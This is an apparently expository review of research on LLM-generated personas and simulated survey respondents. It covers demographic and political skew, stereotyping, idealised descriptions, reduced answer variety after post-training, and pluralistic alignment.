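Li and colleagues generated about a million personas with six open models, then had models vote and answer surveys as these people. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas, those built only from census data came closest to the actual 2024 presidential election result. Each increase in model-written detail moved the simulated voters further left, and when the model wrote the descriptions freely, every state voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted left. Outside politics, the more detailed personas tended to prefer expensive, environmentally friendly cars over cheaper ones, the liberal arts over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

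Age, sex, race and state came from the same census data, so the drift must come from what the models added or from how they acted on that data. Li and colleagues also had each model play personas written by the others. The bias persisted, which suggests that the descriptions are at least partly responsible. A leftward drift was common, but one model, Yi-34B Chat, leaned right.

The descriptions also became more positive as they grew longer. Words such as "proud", "family" and "community" were common, and references to hardship were rare. This is weaker evidence of idealisation than it seems, because a table entry such as "Employed" has no emotional tone, so almost any prose version would score as more positive. The study also has no human-written descriptions for comparison. The political drift is better established because it can be compared with real votes.

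Asking for "diversity in perspectives, backgrounds, and personality traits" in the prompt for free descriptions did not prevent the drift. But the prompt also included a request for a vivid person, which may have encouraged part of the skew, because someone with a cause and a close community makes a more vivid character than someone who watches television and doesn't vote.

### People invented from personality tests

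Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, specified no demographic attributes. They gave five models 826 sets of answers to a 24-question personality test and asked each model to describe a person who fitted each set. The table shows averages over ten runs. The last column comes from five further runs in which the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for "psychoticism", a trait psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour.

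| Model | Women | White | Conservative | Christian | Non-binary | Non-binary, maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 89% | 0% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 99% | 0.1% | 13% | 29% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 3% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 33% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 99% | 43% | 61% | 0.02% | 0.4% |

The personas' average age ranged from about 28 to 32 across models. Most lived in large American cities and worked in fields such as finance, technology, design and health. None was Muslim or Jewish. Amidei and colleagues conclude that models tend to generate young, educated, white, Western people with centrist or progressive views. The racial skew is very strong in four of the five models, but the political skew is less general, since a third or more of the personas from the two Llama models were conservative.

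Some of these results are hard to interpret because no human took the test. GPT-4o simulated the answers from the demographics of a group of students with an average age of about 19, so the personas' youth isn't clearly an error. The simulated people were also implausibly virtuous. They averaged 5.89 out of 6 on the part of the test that detects socially desirable answers, which includes questions such as whether the person has ever taken even a pin that belonged to someone else. Some of the respectability in the five models' personas may therefore come from the input.

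The psychoticism result shows how a model can include many members of a minority and still misrepresent them. A simulation in which nearly every antisocial person is non-binary associates non-binary people with aggression, and Amidei and colleagues know of no research that supports such a link. The models may instead associate non-binary people with unconventionality, which would still be a stereotype, though a less hostile one. The test measures psychoticism partly by asking whether marriage is old-fashioned and whether someone prefers their own way to the rules, and the answers could suggest an unconventional person rather than a dangerous one.

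### Overrepresentation in 41 occupations

Labour statistics are a firmer benchmark. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. For each occupation, they collected 1,000 profiles from DeepSeek and 10,000 from each of the other models, with every profile generated in a separate conversation.

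To measure variety within a job, they used entropy. If women make up a share $w$ of the profiles, it is

$$H=-w\log_2 w-(1-w)\log_2(1-w)$$

Gender balance within each occupation is scored from 0 (only one gender) to 1 (an even split). The average score was 0.66 in the labour statistics, 0.45 for Gemini and between 0.15 and 0.30 for the other three models. For DeepSeek and Mistral, every profile in the typical occupation had the same gender.

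Race varied more than gender, but the proportions were wrong. On average across occupations and models, Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 percentage points and Asian workers by 12, while White workers were underrepresented by 31 points and Black workers by 9.

The White shortfall is partly an artefact of double counting. American labour statistics count a worker who is both White and Hispanic in both groups, while fewer than 1% of the personas had more than one label. A model that labelled such workers only as Hispanic would appear to have too few White people, even if its personas matched the real workforce. If both sources counted each person once, the four average differences would roughly cancel out, but they add up to −11 points. Double counting may therefore explain about a third of the White shortfall. It probably explains little of the Black shortfall, which is more serious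 because Black workers make up a much smaller share of the workforce to begin with. In many occupations, almost none of the personas were Black, though GPT-4 still generated Black personas for a few stereotyped jobs such as security guard and bus driver.

A higher share of Hispanic personas is not necessarily better representation. Gemini's personas nearly matched the real workforce in average racial variety within occupations, yet 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96% of its cooks were Hispanic. All four models overstated the Hispanic share of housekeepers, by about 48 percentage points. A designer who checked only the overall percentage of Hispanic personas might consider the set inclusive, even though those personas are disproportionately in service jobs.

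Other departures from the statistics are harder to judge. Gemini made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in the labour statistics. Some users may welcome this as an aspiration. Three of the four models typically gave men and women in the same job identical salaries, while the median gap in the statistics was $7,592 in men's favour. A fictional workforce with equal pay is idealised, and it would be useless for studying pay discrimination.

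### Flattering stereotypes

Idealisation and stereotyping can occur in the same sentence. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, asked 126 Americans six open questions about themselves, such as their values and their average day. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer as people with the same demographics. They generated 1,512 personas using four prompts, which ranged from race alone to a full profile with age, sex, occupation, birthplace and relationship status.

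One participant, a Black woman in her early fifties who managed engineering projects, wrote about raising five children alone, volunteering as a patient advocate and living with a severely impaired immune system. Given her full profile, GPT-4o wrote about the resilience she had learned as often the only woman and person of colour in the room. Both texts mention hardship, but in GPT-4o's text the hardship comes from her race and sex and is presented as a source of strength.

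Words such as "resilience", "justice" and "jazz" distinguished Black personas from White ones. For Hispanic personas the distinguishing words included "abuela" and "salsa", and for Asian personas "immigrant" and "kimchi". Real people of every race wrote mostly about work, family and daily life.

Two sentiment programs also rated the models' answers as more positive than people's for every racial group. One, VADER, can score text higher just because it is longer, but the other, a neural classifier, gave the same result. It scored Hispanic personas at 0.81 and Hispanic participants at 0.48, a wider gap than between White personas (0.77) and White participants (0.59). Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this "benevolent bias". A check for negative language would miss it because it appears in complimentary words such as "resilient".

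When the prompt gave only race, personas from minority groups also varied less. Semantic diversity was 1.68 for White personas, 1.39 for Black ones and about 1.1 for Asian and American Indian ones. People scored between 1.86 and 1.97 in every group. (The scale appears to be double the usual one, since the average cosine distance in a large set can hardly exceed 1.)

The comparison is not entirely fair. The participants described themselves, while the models received an instruction such as "You are a 32-year-old Black woman". A human writer given so little information might also make race the centre of the answer. Giving the model a full profile is a fairer test, but it raised diversity only slightly. The best of the four prompts closed about a third of the gap between the worst prompt's score and the human score.

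### How a request can invite a stereotype

Prompt wording can explain both faults. Asking for one engineer at a time invites a typical, likeable one every time, as did the request that produced the suburban marketing coordinator. Naming an identity can instead lead the model to write about that identity. Writers usually mention someone's race when it matters to what follows, so a model that has learned this convention will treat the label as a cue to write about race.

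This explanation accounts for the lack of variety in the occupational profiles better than for their content. A model that always chose the most common kind of worker would make every housekeeper Hispanic if Hispanic people were the largest group in that job, and every chef a man, since only 23% of American chefs are women. Yet all four models made most chefs women. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender was the opposite of the real one, and 20 of these reversals were towards women. Mistral overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 percentage points, so its typical biologist also differs from the typical American one. Van der Linden and colleagues used one fixed prompt and suggest that future work compare prompts for "a typical" engineer and "a random" one, which would test this explanation directly.

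### Experiments that change only the wording

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) used the same five instruction-tuned models throughout and varied how the prompt introduced a person. The prompt addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), asked it to think of such a person, or presented the facts as an interview. Each of these three formats stated the identity in plain words, stated it in the language of a form ("a person of gender female"), or implied it with a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". They tested all nine combinations on 15 groups defined by race and gender.

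Prompt wording sometimes had a very large effect. When an English prompt asked OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8% of the self-descriptions were in a language other than English. When the interview format was used with the same identity, none were.

Lutz and colleagues also counted *marked words*, which a model uses significantly more often for one group than for White or male personas. Surnames and interviews each reduced the count in all five models and narrowed the differences between groups. For self-descriptions, their regression estimates imply that a surname in an interview would shrink those differences by 78% to 96% compared with a direct, explicit label, if the two effects add up. Semantic diversity improved in three models, but not consistently in the two that did worst overall, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Averaged over all prompts, descriptions of non-binary, Hispanic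 and Middle Eastern people remained more uniform and more stereotyped than those of other groups.

Surnames may reduce stereotyping partly because they convey identity less clearly. Some names that are common among Black Americans led models to invent French people, such as a history enthusiast from Paris called Mr. Jeanbaptiste. Such personas will show fewer stereotypes of Black Americans because they aren't Black Americans. The interview result is more convincing because an interview prompt can include race and gender explicitly. It also fits the argument by Wang and colleagues that identity labels mostly introduce text *about* a group, since an interview presents the person as the speaker.

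Adding detail to the prompt has been less successful. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,144 profiles with 26 attributes each, from social class to hobbies and criminal record. They had eight instruction-tuned models take a 44-question personality test as these people, then compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans. *Coverage*, the share of real respondents who had at least one persona with similar answers, ranged from 6% to 80%, and increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely raised it.

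The models that followed the profiles most closely exaggerated the differences between people. Xiao and colleagues divided the gap between personas with high and low levels of a trait by the spread within each group. They got 7.7 to 13.7 for these models, which they contrast with 0.1 to 0.5 for typical differences between groups of people. That contrast overstates the exaggeration, because the prompts assigned these personas a high or low level of the trait. If a trait follows a normal distribution, the top and bottom thirds of the population differ by about 4 on the same measure. The models' gaps are still two to three times as large.

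When the personas introduced themselves, they mentioned gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but social class only 23%. Researchers can therefore specify a poor person in the prompt and still get an introduction that never mentions poverty.

Asking for unusual people does not always help either. *Synonymix* (2026) reports that generated life stories with different facts kept mentioning a fluorescent lamp and a kitchen floor. The same details returned when the model was asked for less probable stories.

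Planning the whole population at once seems to work better. *Persona Generators* (2026) chooses a varied set of people before writing each description, and uses a language model to improve the generating program over many rounds. The best programs covered a much wider range of traits and opinions than the alternatives. They also matched real human trait distributions better than methods designed to copy human statistics. Mozo Quesada and colleagues used a similar two-step procedure to make characters' names more varied. Models can evidently produce a wider range of people than they do when each person is requested separately.

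### The cause of the default

Better prompts can remove much of the stereotyping, but this doesn't explain why the default chef is a woman or the default Black engineer is resilient. Something in training produced those defaults. Since users mostly write simple requests, most of them will get these defaults.

van der Linden and colleagues suspect shared training data, because models from four companies in three countries make similar errors. They attribute the unexpected female majorities to overcorrection by safety training. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither follows from the data. Companies also use similar post-training methods and sometimes train on one another's outputs, which could produce the same agreement.

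None of the four audits tested a base model. Xiao and colleagues didn't either, because base models can't reliably follow an instruction to play a persona. They call alignment a "plausible, though unproven" contributor. They found that extra training for role-play reduced coverage, from 47% to 16% in one Llama model, but that model had already been through post-training.

Interviews may avoid the problem, because a base model can continue a transcript without following any instruction. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for simulated surveys, already obtains life stories this way, by giving base models questions from a real interview project. Researchers could give the same transcript to a base model and its instruction-tuned version, then compare the occupations, hardships and tone of the life stories. The result might understate the effect of post-training on ordinary requests, since interviews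 also make tuned models' responses less stereotyped.

The effects of a prompt can also carry over to other models when the output is used as training data. According to *NeMo Data Designer*, the Allen Institute for AI used Nvidia's American personas to generate about 220,000 examples for each version of the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think. Those personas start from census statistics, which should limit the skew in the attributes the statistics cover. But a model filled in the rest of each description with its own defaults, and developers who train on such examples may pass those defaults on to new models.

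## Simulated survey respondents: aligned and unaligned models compared with people

In *silicon sampling*, a researcher describes a series of invented people to a model, has it answer the same question as each of them, and tallies the answers as in a poll. Argyle and colleagues, who named the method in 2023, say it depends on *algorithmic fidelity*, which means that backgrounds and opinions must be correlated in the model's answers much as they are in the population.

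Real survey answers are a firmer benchmark than stories, which have no known correct distribution of characters' circumstances. A survey shows what share of people want more public spending on health insurance, for example, and how that share differs between groups. Models can also choose from the same options as people, so researchers can compare percentages instead of judging tone. The benchmark is still imperfect, because people shade their answers towards what sounds acceptable, and opinions may have changed between the survey and the model's training.

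### Six open models before and after post-training

*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compares base and tuned versions of six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. It calls the tuned versions "aligned", though they went through all of post-training.

In the first experiment, each prompt gave a speaker an identity and an attitude, such as a Democrat who dislikes Republicans, and asked for the speaker's opinion of that group. A third of the 450 prompts specified dislike. About a third of the base models' replies were negative, matching that share, compared with 9% of the tuned models'. Nearly 80% of the base models' replies fitted the stated attitude, almost 20 percentage points more than the tuned models' replies. The tuned models' figures come from a prompt that told them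 not to editorialise. Given the same bare prompt as the base models, they moralised in about 40% of their replies.

The gap depended on the topic, which suggests that it came more from alignment training than from the rest of post-training. When Lyman and colleagues asked the same speakers about cargo shorts, the tuned models were no less negative than the base models and slightly more likely to give an opinion. Training for brevity or correct formatting would probably not make a model reluctant to criticise people but still willing to criticise shorts. However, the reluctance was broad, since tuned models were also much less willing to give opinions about people whose favourite colour is orange, a group that presumably needs no protection.

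The second experiment compared the models with 1,322 Americans who, in an earlier survey, had each listed four words that describe Democrats and four that describe Republicans. The models did the same task in the role of each respondent, given that person's party, ideology, age, gender and socio-economic status. The base models chose more negative words than people did, and the tuned models chose more positive ones. People and base models both used harsher words for Republicans than for Democrats, but this difference was much smaller in the tuned models.

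This is unusually direct evidence of idealisation because it compares the models' output with what people actually wrote. The base models erred in the opposite direction, so they were not realistic before post-training either. Olmo 3's narratives about workers became less positive after post-training, but it was prompted to describe challenges in a worker's life, while the models here were prompted to judge a political party.

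Post-training also brought some improvements. The tuned models came closer to people in how often they described a party by the social groups in it. With one exception, their word lists also either revealed the supposed writer's own party about as clearly as human lists do or came closer to doing so than the base models' lists. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is always better for silicon sampling. As in other comparisons with base models, some of the differences may come from the prompts.

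### Variation within a person and between people

Simulated respondents can give varied answers even when they don't differ from one another. Suppose 100 respondents each name a colour for "jealousy" twice. If they choose between green and red at random each time, the overall split is about even, but one respondent's two answers differ as often as answers from two different respondents. If half always say green and half always say red, the split is still even, but all the variation comes from differences between respondents.

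Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to separate these cases. They had each model play 150 people and give a colour twice for each of 199 words, as human participants had done. Their score for a word is

$$d=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|w_s-b|}{\sqrt 2}$$

where $S$ is the number of respondents, $w_s$ is the visible difference between the two colours that respondent $s$ chose, and $b$ is the average difference between colours chosen by different respondents. People averaged 15.82, and no model came near that.

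The score does not separate the two cases as well as it should, because it takes the absolute difference for each respondent before averaging. If green and red are 40 units apart, $b$ is about 20. Consistent respondents have a $w_s$ of 0, while random ones have 0 or 40, so $w_s$ always differs from $b$ by about 20 and both groups score about 14. A lower score could therefore mean less randomness rather than fewer points of view.

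The second task avoids this problem. Respondents judged which of two things was more like a third, for instance whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model then grouped respondents by their patterns of judgement and estimated the probability that more than one concept was present. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. For language models, it was generally much lower, and they mostly did not show more variety about politicians than about animals.

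Murthy and colleagues conclude that no model, aligned or not, reached human-like diversity, although a few non-aligned models reached the human level on the similarity task. Alignment lowered the colour score by about 0.5 and the probability of multiple concepts by about 0.08. If the 0.5 is on the same scale as the human average, it is only about 3% of that average, so most of the models' shortfall in colours must have another cause.

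This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of preference training than the one by Lyman and colleagues, because most of the "non-aligned" models had already been trained to follow instructions. But four of the five aligned models were trained on AI judgements instead of human ones, and some pairs shared only a base model. For example, Mistral-Instruct and its aligned counterpart, Zephyr, came from different developers and may have been trained on different example answers.

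Placing an unrelated Wikipedia sentence before the question raised diversity more than describing a persona did, even when the sentence's words were scrambled. This added diversity is hard to interpret as a gain in human points of view.

### When a base model's variety is only noise

Random answers can also make a base model look more human than it is. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly survey. The models favoured certain answer positions and labels, especially the letter A. After the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models gave every option nearly the same probability, whatever the question. For example, Americans are split almost evenly by sex but few have given birth in the past year, and the models' answers barely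 reflected this difference. Such a model will seem to represent whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) avoided the lettered options by interviewing the models. It used three pairs of base and tuned models and 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey. The models answered in their own words, and another model matched each reply to one of the survey's four options. In a separate test, the models estimated what percentage of people would choose each option. The table shows the average distance from the real distribution, so lower is better.

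| | Answering as individuals, base | Answering as individuals, tuned | Stating percentages, base | Stating percentages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Giving each option an equal share would score 0.582. Two of the three tuned models scored worse than that when they answered as individuals, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. The base models scored better than equal shares, so their answers were not just noise. But this measure gives credit for answers that fall on a neighbouring option. On a stricter measure without that credit, the base models beat equal shares in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

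Post-training evidently does not erase a model's information about disagreement, since two of the three tuned models were clearly better at stating the percentages. Similarly, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang found in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* that estimates read from a model's internal activity matched human answers 52% to 66% better than its outputs did. A researcher who wants only percentages can ask for them directly, but they cannot replace a thousand different interviews.

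In *SimBench*, base models had an advantage on divisive questions, starting at an entropy of about 0.8, where 1 means an even split. For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of roughly 76% to 24%.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tracked how the spread of a model's answers shrank during post-training. The test used 10,000 answers to the World Values Survey from 12 countries and a short description of each respondent's background and values. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by the standard deviation of people's answers.

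| Model | Spread relative to people | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| Tulu 3 70B after SFT | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| Tulu 3 70B after DPO | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| Tulu 3 70B after RLVR | 0.60 | 50.6% |

The base model's answers were more spread out than people's. SFT halved the spread, and preference training restored a little of it. This agrees with the evidence from Olmo 3 that SFT removes most of the variety, and it is evidence against singling out preference training as the cause. The base model again received a different form of prompt, so some of the drop between it and the SFT model may not come from training.

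None of the four versions predicted individuals' answers well. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time.

### What a demographic profile changes

If a model can take on other people's perspectives, its answers should move closer to a group's answers when the prompt describes a member of that group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, using ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive a text is. They compared the whole distribution of ratings because averages can hide disagreement. For example, four men and four women gave one comment the same average offensiveness rating, but the men all chose one of two neighbouring ratings, while the women's ranged from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive".

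Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of 11 base models but only 5 of 12 instruction-tuned models. Among the other instruction-tuned models, it made no difference for 2 and worsened the match for 5. Base models spread their probabilities widely, which could have produced a misleading gain, so the researchers also checked how often a model's most likely rating was the group's most common one. By that measure, adding a profile also helped 10 of the 11 base models.

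The harm fell mainly on minority groups. When a tuned model rated offensiveness, telling it to answer as a Black person made its ratings less similar to Black raters' than giving it no profile. The similarity fell most for Black women.

This is good evidence that post-training changes how models respond to a profile, but it does not make base models the better choice for this task. Without a profile, the tuned models were 0.077 closer to people than the base models were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a profile brought the base models only 0.014 closer on average. Much of that gain may have had little to do with the group in the prompt, because base models overrated offensiveness without a profile and most profiles lowered their ratings.

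The published averages allow a more direct test. Subtracting the White raters' average from the Black raters' average gives the real difference between the groups, and the same subtraction on the models' averages under the two profiles gives the difference the models produced.

| Black minus White, on a scale from 0 to 1 | People | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
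| Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Politeness | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |

The base models reproduced the difference in offensiveness ratings almost exactly, while the tuned models exaggerated it by half. The tuned models came closer than the base models on intimacy, and both kinds of model moved in the wrong direction on politeness. Occhipinti and colleagues describe the tuned models as following a stereotype of the group, which fits the offensiveness results best. Women and men rated offensiveness almost identically, yet giving the tuned models a woman's profile raised their ratings by 0.039.

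Political groups show the exaggeration more clearly. In the interviews by Grief-Albert and colleagues, differences between groups such as Democrats, Republicans and Protestants were about 70% of their real size in the base models and about twice their real size in the tuned ones. A tuned model can therefore exaggerate the differences between groups while understating the differences within them. A researcher who looked only at the total spread might miss both errors, because they partly cancel out.

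*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports the same over-reliance on profiles in newer commercial models. It built 14,000 synthetic respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey and compared the two groups' answers to 15 questions. As a share of the total variance in people's answers, the variance explained by the profile was 19% for the participants, 47% for GPT-5 mini and 62% for Gemini. Real people with the same background disagreed on many points where the models gave nearly uniform answers. The study didn't include base models, so it can't show when the over-reliance began.

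### Narrow answers from an ordinary statistical model

Some narrowing would occur even if nobody had aligned anything. Suppose a profile explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in people's answers, and a program gives its best guess for each person. The best guesses then have a spread of

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{guesses}}}{\sigma_{\text{people}}}=\sqrt{R^2}$$

With the 19% from the European survey, the ratio is about 0.44. A perfect forecaster's answers would therefore have less than half the spread of people's answers, unless it also imitated the unpredictable part of what people say.

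Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, found such narrowing in practice. They predicted Taiwanese voters' answers to 14 questions from the voters' backgrounds and their answers to 28 other questions. Predictions from a random forest, a standard statistical method with no alignment training, had 72% of the spread of the voters' real answers. Predictions from three language models had 67% to 85%, and two of the models exceeded the random forest. The random forest predicted more answers correctly (58%, against 52% for the best language model), but it had been trained on data from other voters in the same survey.

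Ku and colleagues also found that the effects of removing refusal behaviour on accuracy and variety differed between model families. Refusal is only one part of alignment training, so this result provides little evidence about the effects of the other parts, such as learning from raters' preferences.

The same reasoning applies to the World Values Survey figures, because Ziaei switched off randomness in the main test and recorded only each model's most likely answer. A spread below 1 is therefore partly a result of good guessing. But good guessing can't explain why the spread halved after SFT while accuracy hardly changed. The lack of randomness didn't always cause the narrowing either. In a version of Tulu 3 with further DPO on survey answers, restoring normal randomness raised the spread only from 0.50 to 0.51.

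That extra training had raised the share of correct answers to 57.9% and lowered the spread from 0.64 to 0.50. For Nigeria, the spread of simulated answers was just 11% of the spread among people. By contrast, Skobelev and colleagues brought models close to human variety by training them on survey answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning raised the average variance from 0.06 to 0.09, compared with 0.10 in people.

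The conflict probably comes from what the training rewarded. SFT tends to reproduce the spread of answers in its examples. Ziaei's DPO instead trained the model to prefer one respondent's answer to another's, which favours the most likely answer for each kind of person. Ziaei also tried SFT on a smaller model and found a slight narrowing, but recorded only the model's most likely answers, so the test could not detect variety in the probabilities of other answers.

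### Rewording questions that have an approved answer

Survey researchers know that wording affects how honestly people answer sensitive questions. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested whether wording techniques used with people also work on models. Three instruction-tuned models each answered ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies as 5,441 invented respondents. Nine of the questions had an answer that sounded more socially acceptable, such as raising public spending to help people pay for health insurance.

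For a question like that one, the gap is the share of simulated respondents who chose the approved answer minus the share of real people who did. If 70% of the model's respondents and 50% of people chose it, the gap is +0.2. For questions with an ordered scale, the researchers compared average positions instead. They tried four changes:

- They reworded the question neutrally and in the third person, asking what "this respondent" would think.
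- They reversed the question's meaning, where possible.
- They told the model to value logic and evidence.
- They added a preamble that asked for sincerity and promised not to judge.

They also tried the third person without the other edits. The lower rows of the table show how each change affected the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction. Negative numbers mean the answers moved closer to people's.

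| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, original wording | +0.224 | +0.117 | +0.187 |
| Average size of gap, original wording | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Neutral and third-person wording | −0.065 | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Third person only | −0.064 | +0.029 | −0.043 |
| Reversed question (six questions) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Appeal to logic | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042 |
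| Promise not to judge | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065 |

On average, all three models chose approved answers more often than people did. Third-person wording helped two of them, consistently enough across questions to be convincing, but it removed only about a fifth of the gap. Nothing reliably helped the larger Llama model, which chose approved answers too often on some questions and too rarely on others, such as gay marriage, where there was no excess to remove.

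The promise not to judge made GPT-4.1 mini's answers worse. Chapala and colleagues suggest that a request for sincerity may make the situation look more like a test, though their experiment can't confirm this. Reversing a question sometimes changed its meaning. For example, the question about a man who works while a woman looks after the home became one about a couple who share both, and people could have good reasons to answer the two versions differently.

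These results only partly support the prompt explanation. Changing only the prompt's wording changed the model's answers, but most of the gap remained. Alignment training may have caused the rest, as the researchers suspect, but they did not test a base model.

Politics could also be a cause, because the approved answer was always the more left-leaning one. Only the questions on drug addiction and gender roles divided left and right weakly enough for a cleaner test. GPT-4.1 mini's gap was +0.301 on drug addiction and −0.048 on gender roles, so the model did not simply choose whatever sounded most acceptable.

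## Contested questions: whether viewpoints disappear or have to be asked for

A survey makes each simulated respondent pick one option, but a user who asks a chatbot whether the state should cap rents usually gets several paragraphs, which can include more than one opinion. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways besides steerability for a model to represent a divided public. A model with *distributional pluralism* gives each answer as often as a stated population does. A model with *Overton pluralism* sets out all the reasonable answers in a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

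Suppose 55% of the public wants a cap on rents, 20% wants no cap, 15% wants a cap only in large cities, and 10% wants the state to build homes instead. Three models each answer the question 100 times.

| | Distributional | Overton | Majority only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of one answer | One position | All four positions | The 55% position |
| Content of 100 answers | Positions split about 55, 20, 15 and 10 | The same overview 100 times | The same opinion 100 times |
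| Chance that a user who asks once reads the 10% position | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Chance that two answers match | 38% | 100% | 100% |

The Overton model and the majority-only model would score equally low on variety across answers, so Olmo 3's loss of variety on contested topics is compatible with either.

Which kind of pluralism is better depends on the task. A poll needs one answer from each simulated voter, not a list of four positions, but someone deciding how to vote would probably rather read all four. Distributional pluralism requires someone to choose which population the model should match, and the model then repeats that population's common opinions even if they are harmful. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and it can create false balance by giving a fringe position as much room as a well-supported one.

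Overton pluralism also does little for invented people. A chatbot can explain four positions on rent in one answer, but it can't make one character both a bankrupt farmer and a surgeon. Variety in personas and protagonists has to come from differences between outputs.

### Do longer answers make up for lost variety?

There is good evidence that post-training reduces distributional pluralism. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to each possible answer with the real distribution on seven datasets, including an international opinion survey. They report that the instruction-tuned version was further from the real distribution than the base version on every task, though their figures show one exception in 21 comparisons. One task was to make random draws from an urn, and two of the three model families got worse at it after instruction tuning.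 That task involves no political opinions, so at least some of the loss is not caused by models avoiding unwelcome views.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) accept that answers become more alike after alignment, but argue that little of value is lost. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open questions from sources such as community forums. On the controversial questions, the chat version's answers were about 11 times as long as the base model's. GPT-4 sorted these answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat version's presented both.

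GPT-4 also judged how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of it the chat version's answer covered. Base-model answers with content that the chat version left out tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues found no evidence of systematic suppression of particular viewpoints. They conclude that post-training mostly discards poor answers and combines the useful ones into a longer response.

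This is a serious objection to treating any fall in a diversity score as a loss of viewpoints, but the test could easily have missed a minority view:

- "Both" covers only two positions. An answer to the rent question that presented the case for and against a cap would count as "both", yet it would omit the positions of a quarter of the public.
- The researchers drew five base-model answers per question. A position that appears in 10% of the base model's answers has only a 41% chance of appearing in a set of five.
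- GPT-4 is itself an instruction-tuned model. If training had taught it to dislike a viewpoint, it might rate answers expressing that viewpoint as unhelpful, and the loss would then look like quality control.

In some chatbots, length also can't make up for the similarity between answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions were less than a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's and even more alike. Lake and colleagues also acknowledge that the study covered only two English datasets and open models of up to 7 billion parameters.

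Their other experiment tested whether a base model could imitate its chat version without further training. They put examples of the chat version's answers in the prompt and, in the most successful method, also a summary of the answer to be imitated. On the open questions, the base model's answers reached a similarity in wording of 0.33 with the target, compared with 0.34 between two of the chat version's own answers. They take this as support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that post-training mostly selects from behaviour the base model already has.

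The base model got much of the content from the summary, so the experiment is better evidence that a base model can write like a chatbot than that it would produce the same points on its own. Even if a base model can do everything its chat version does, it may also have abilities that the chat version has lost, which the experiment doesn't test.

### How many people find their own view in an answer?

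A more demanding test is to ask people whether an answer represents them. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans, who each answered three of 60 questions in their own words. The participants voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight chatbots' answers represented their perspective. A chatbot counted as covering a viewpoint if the group that held it rated its answer at least 4 on average.

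The score is the share of viewpoints covered. On gun control, for instance, there were six, so an answer that represented only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and a group of 5% with a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting the groups by size would raise this to 0.66.

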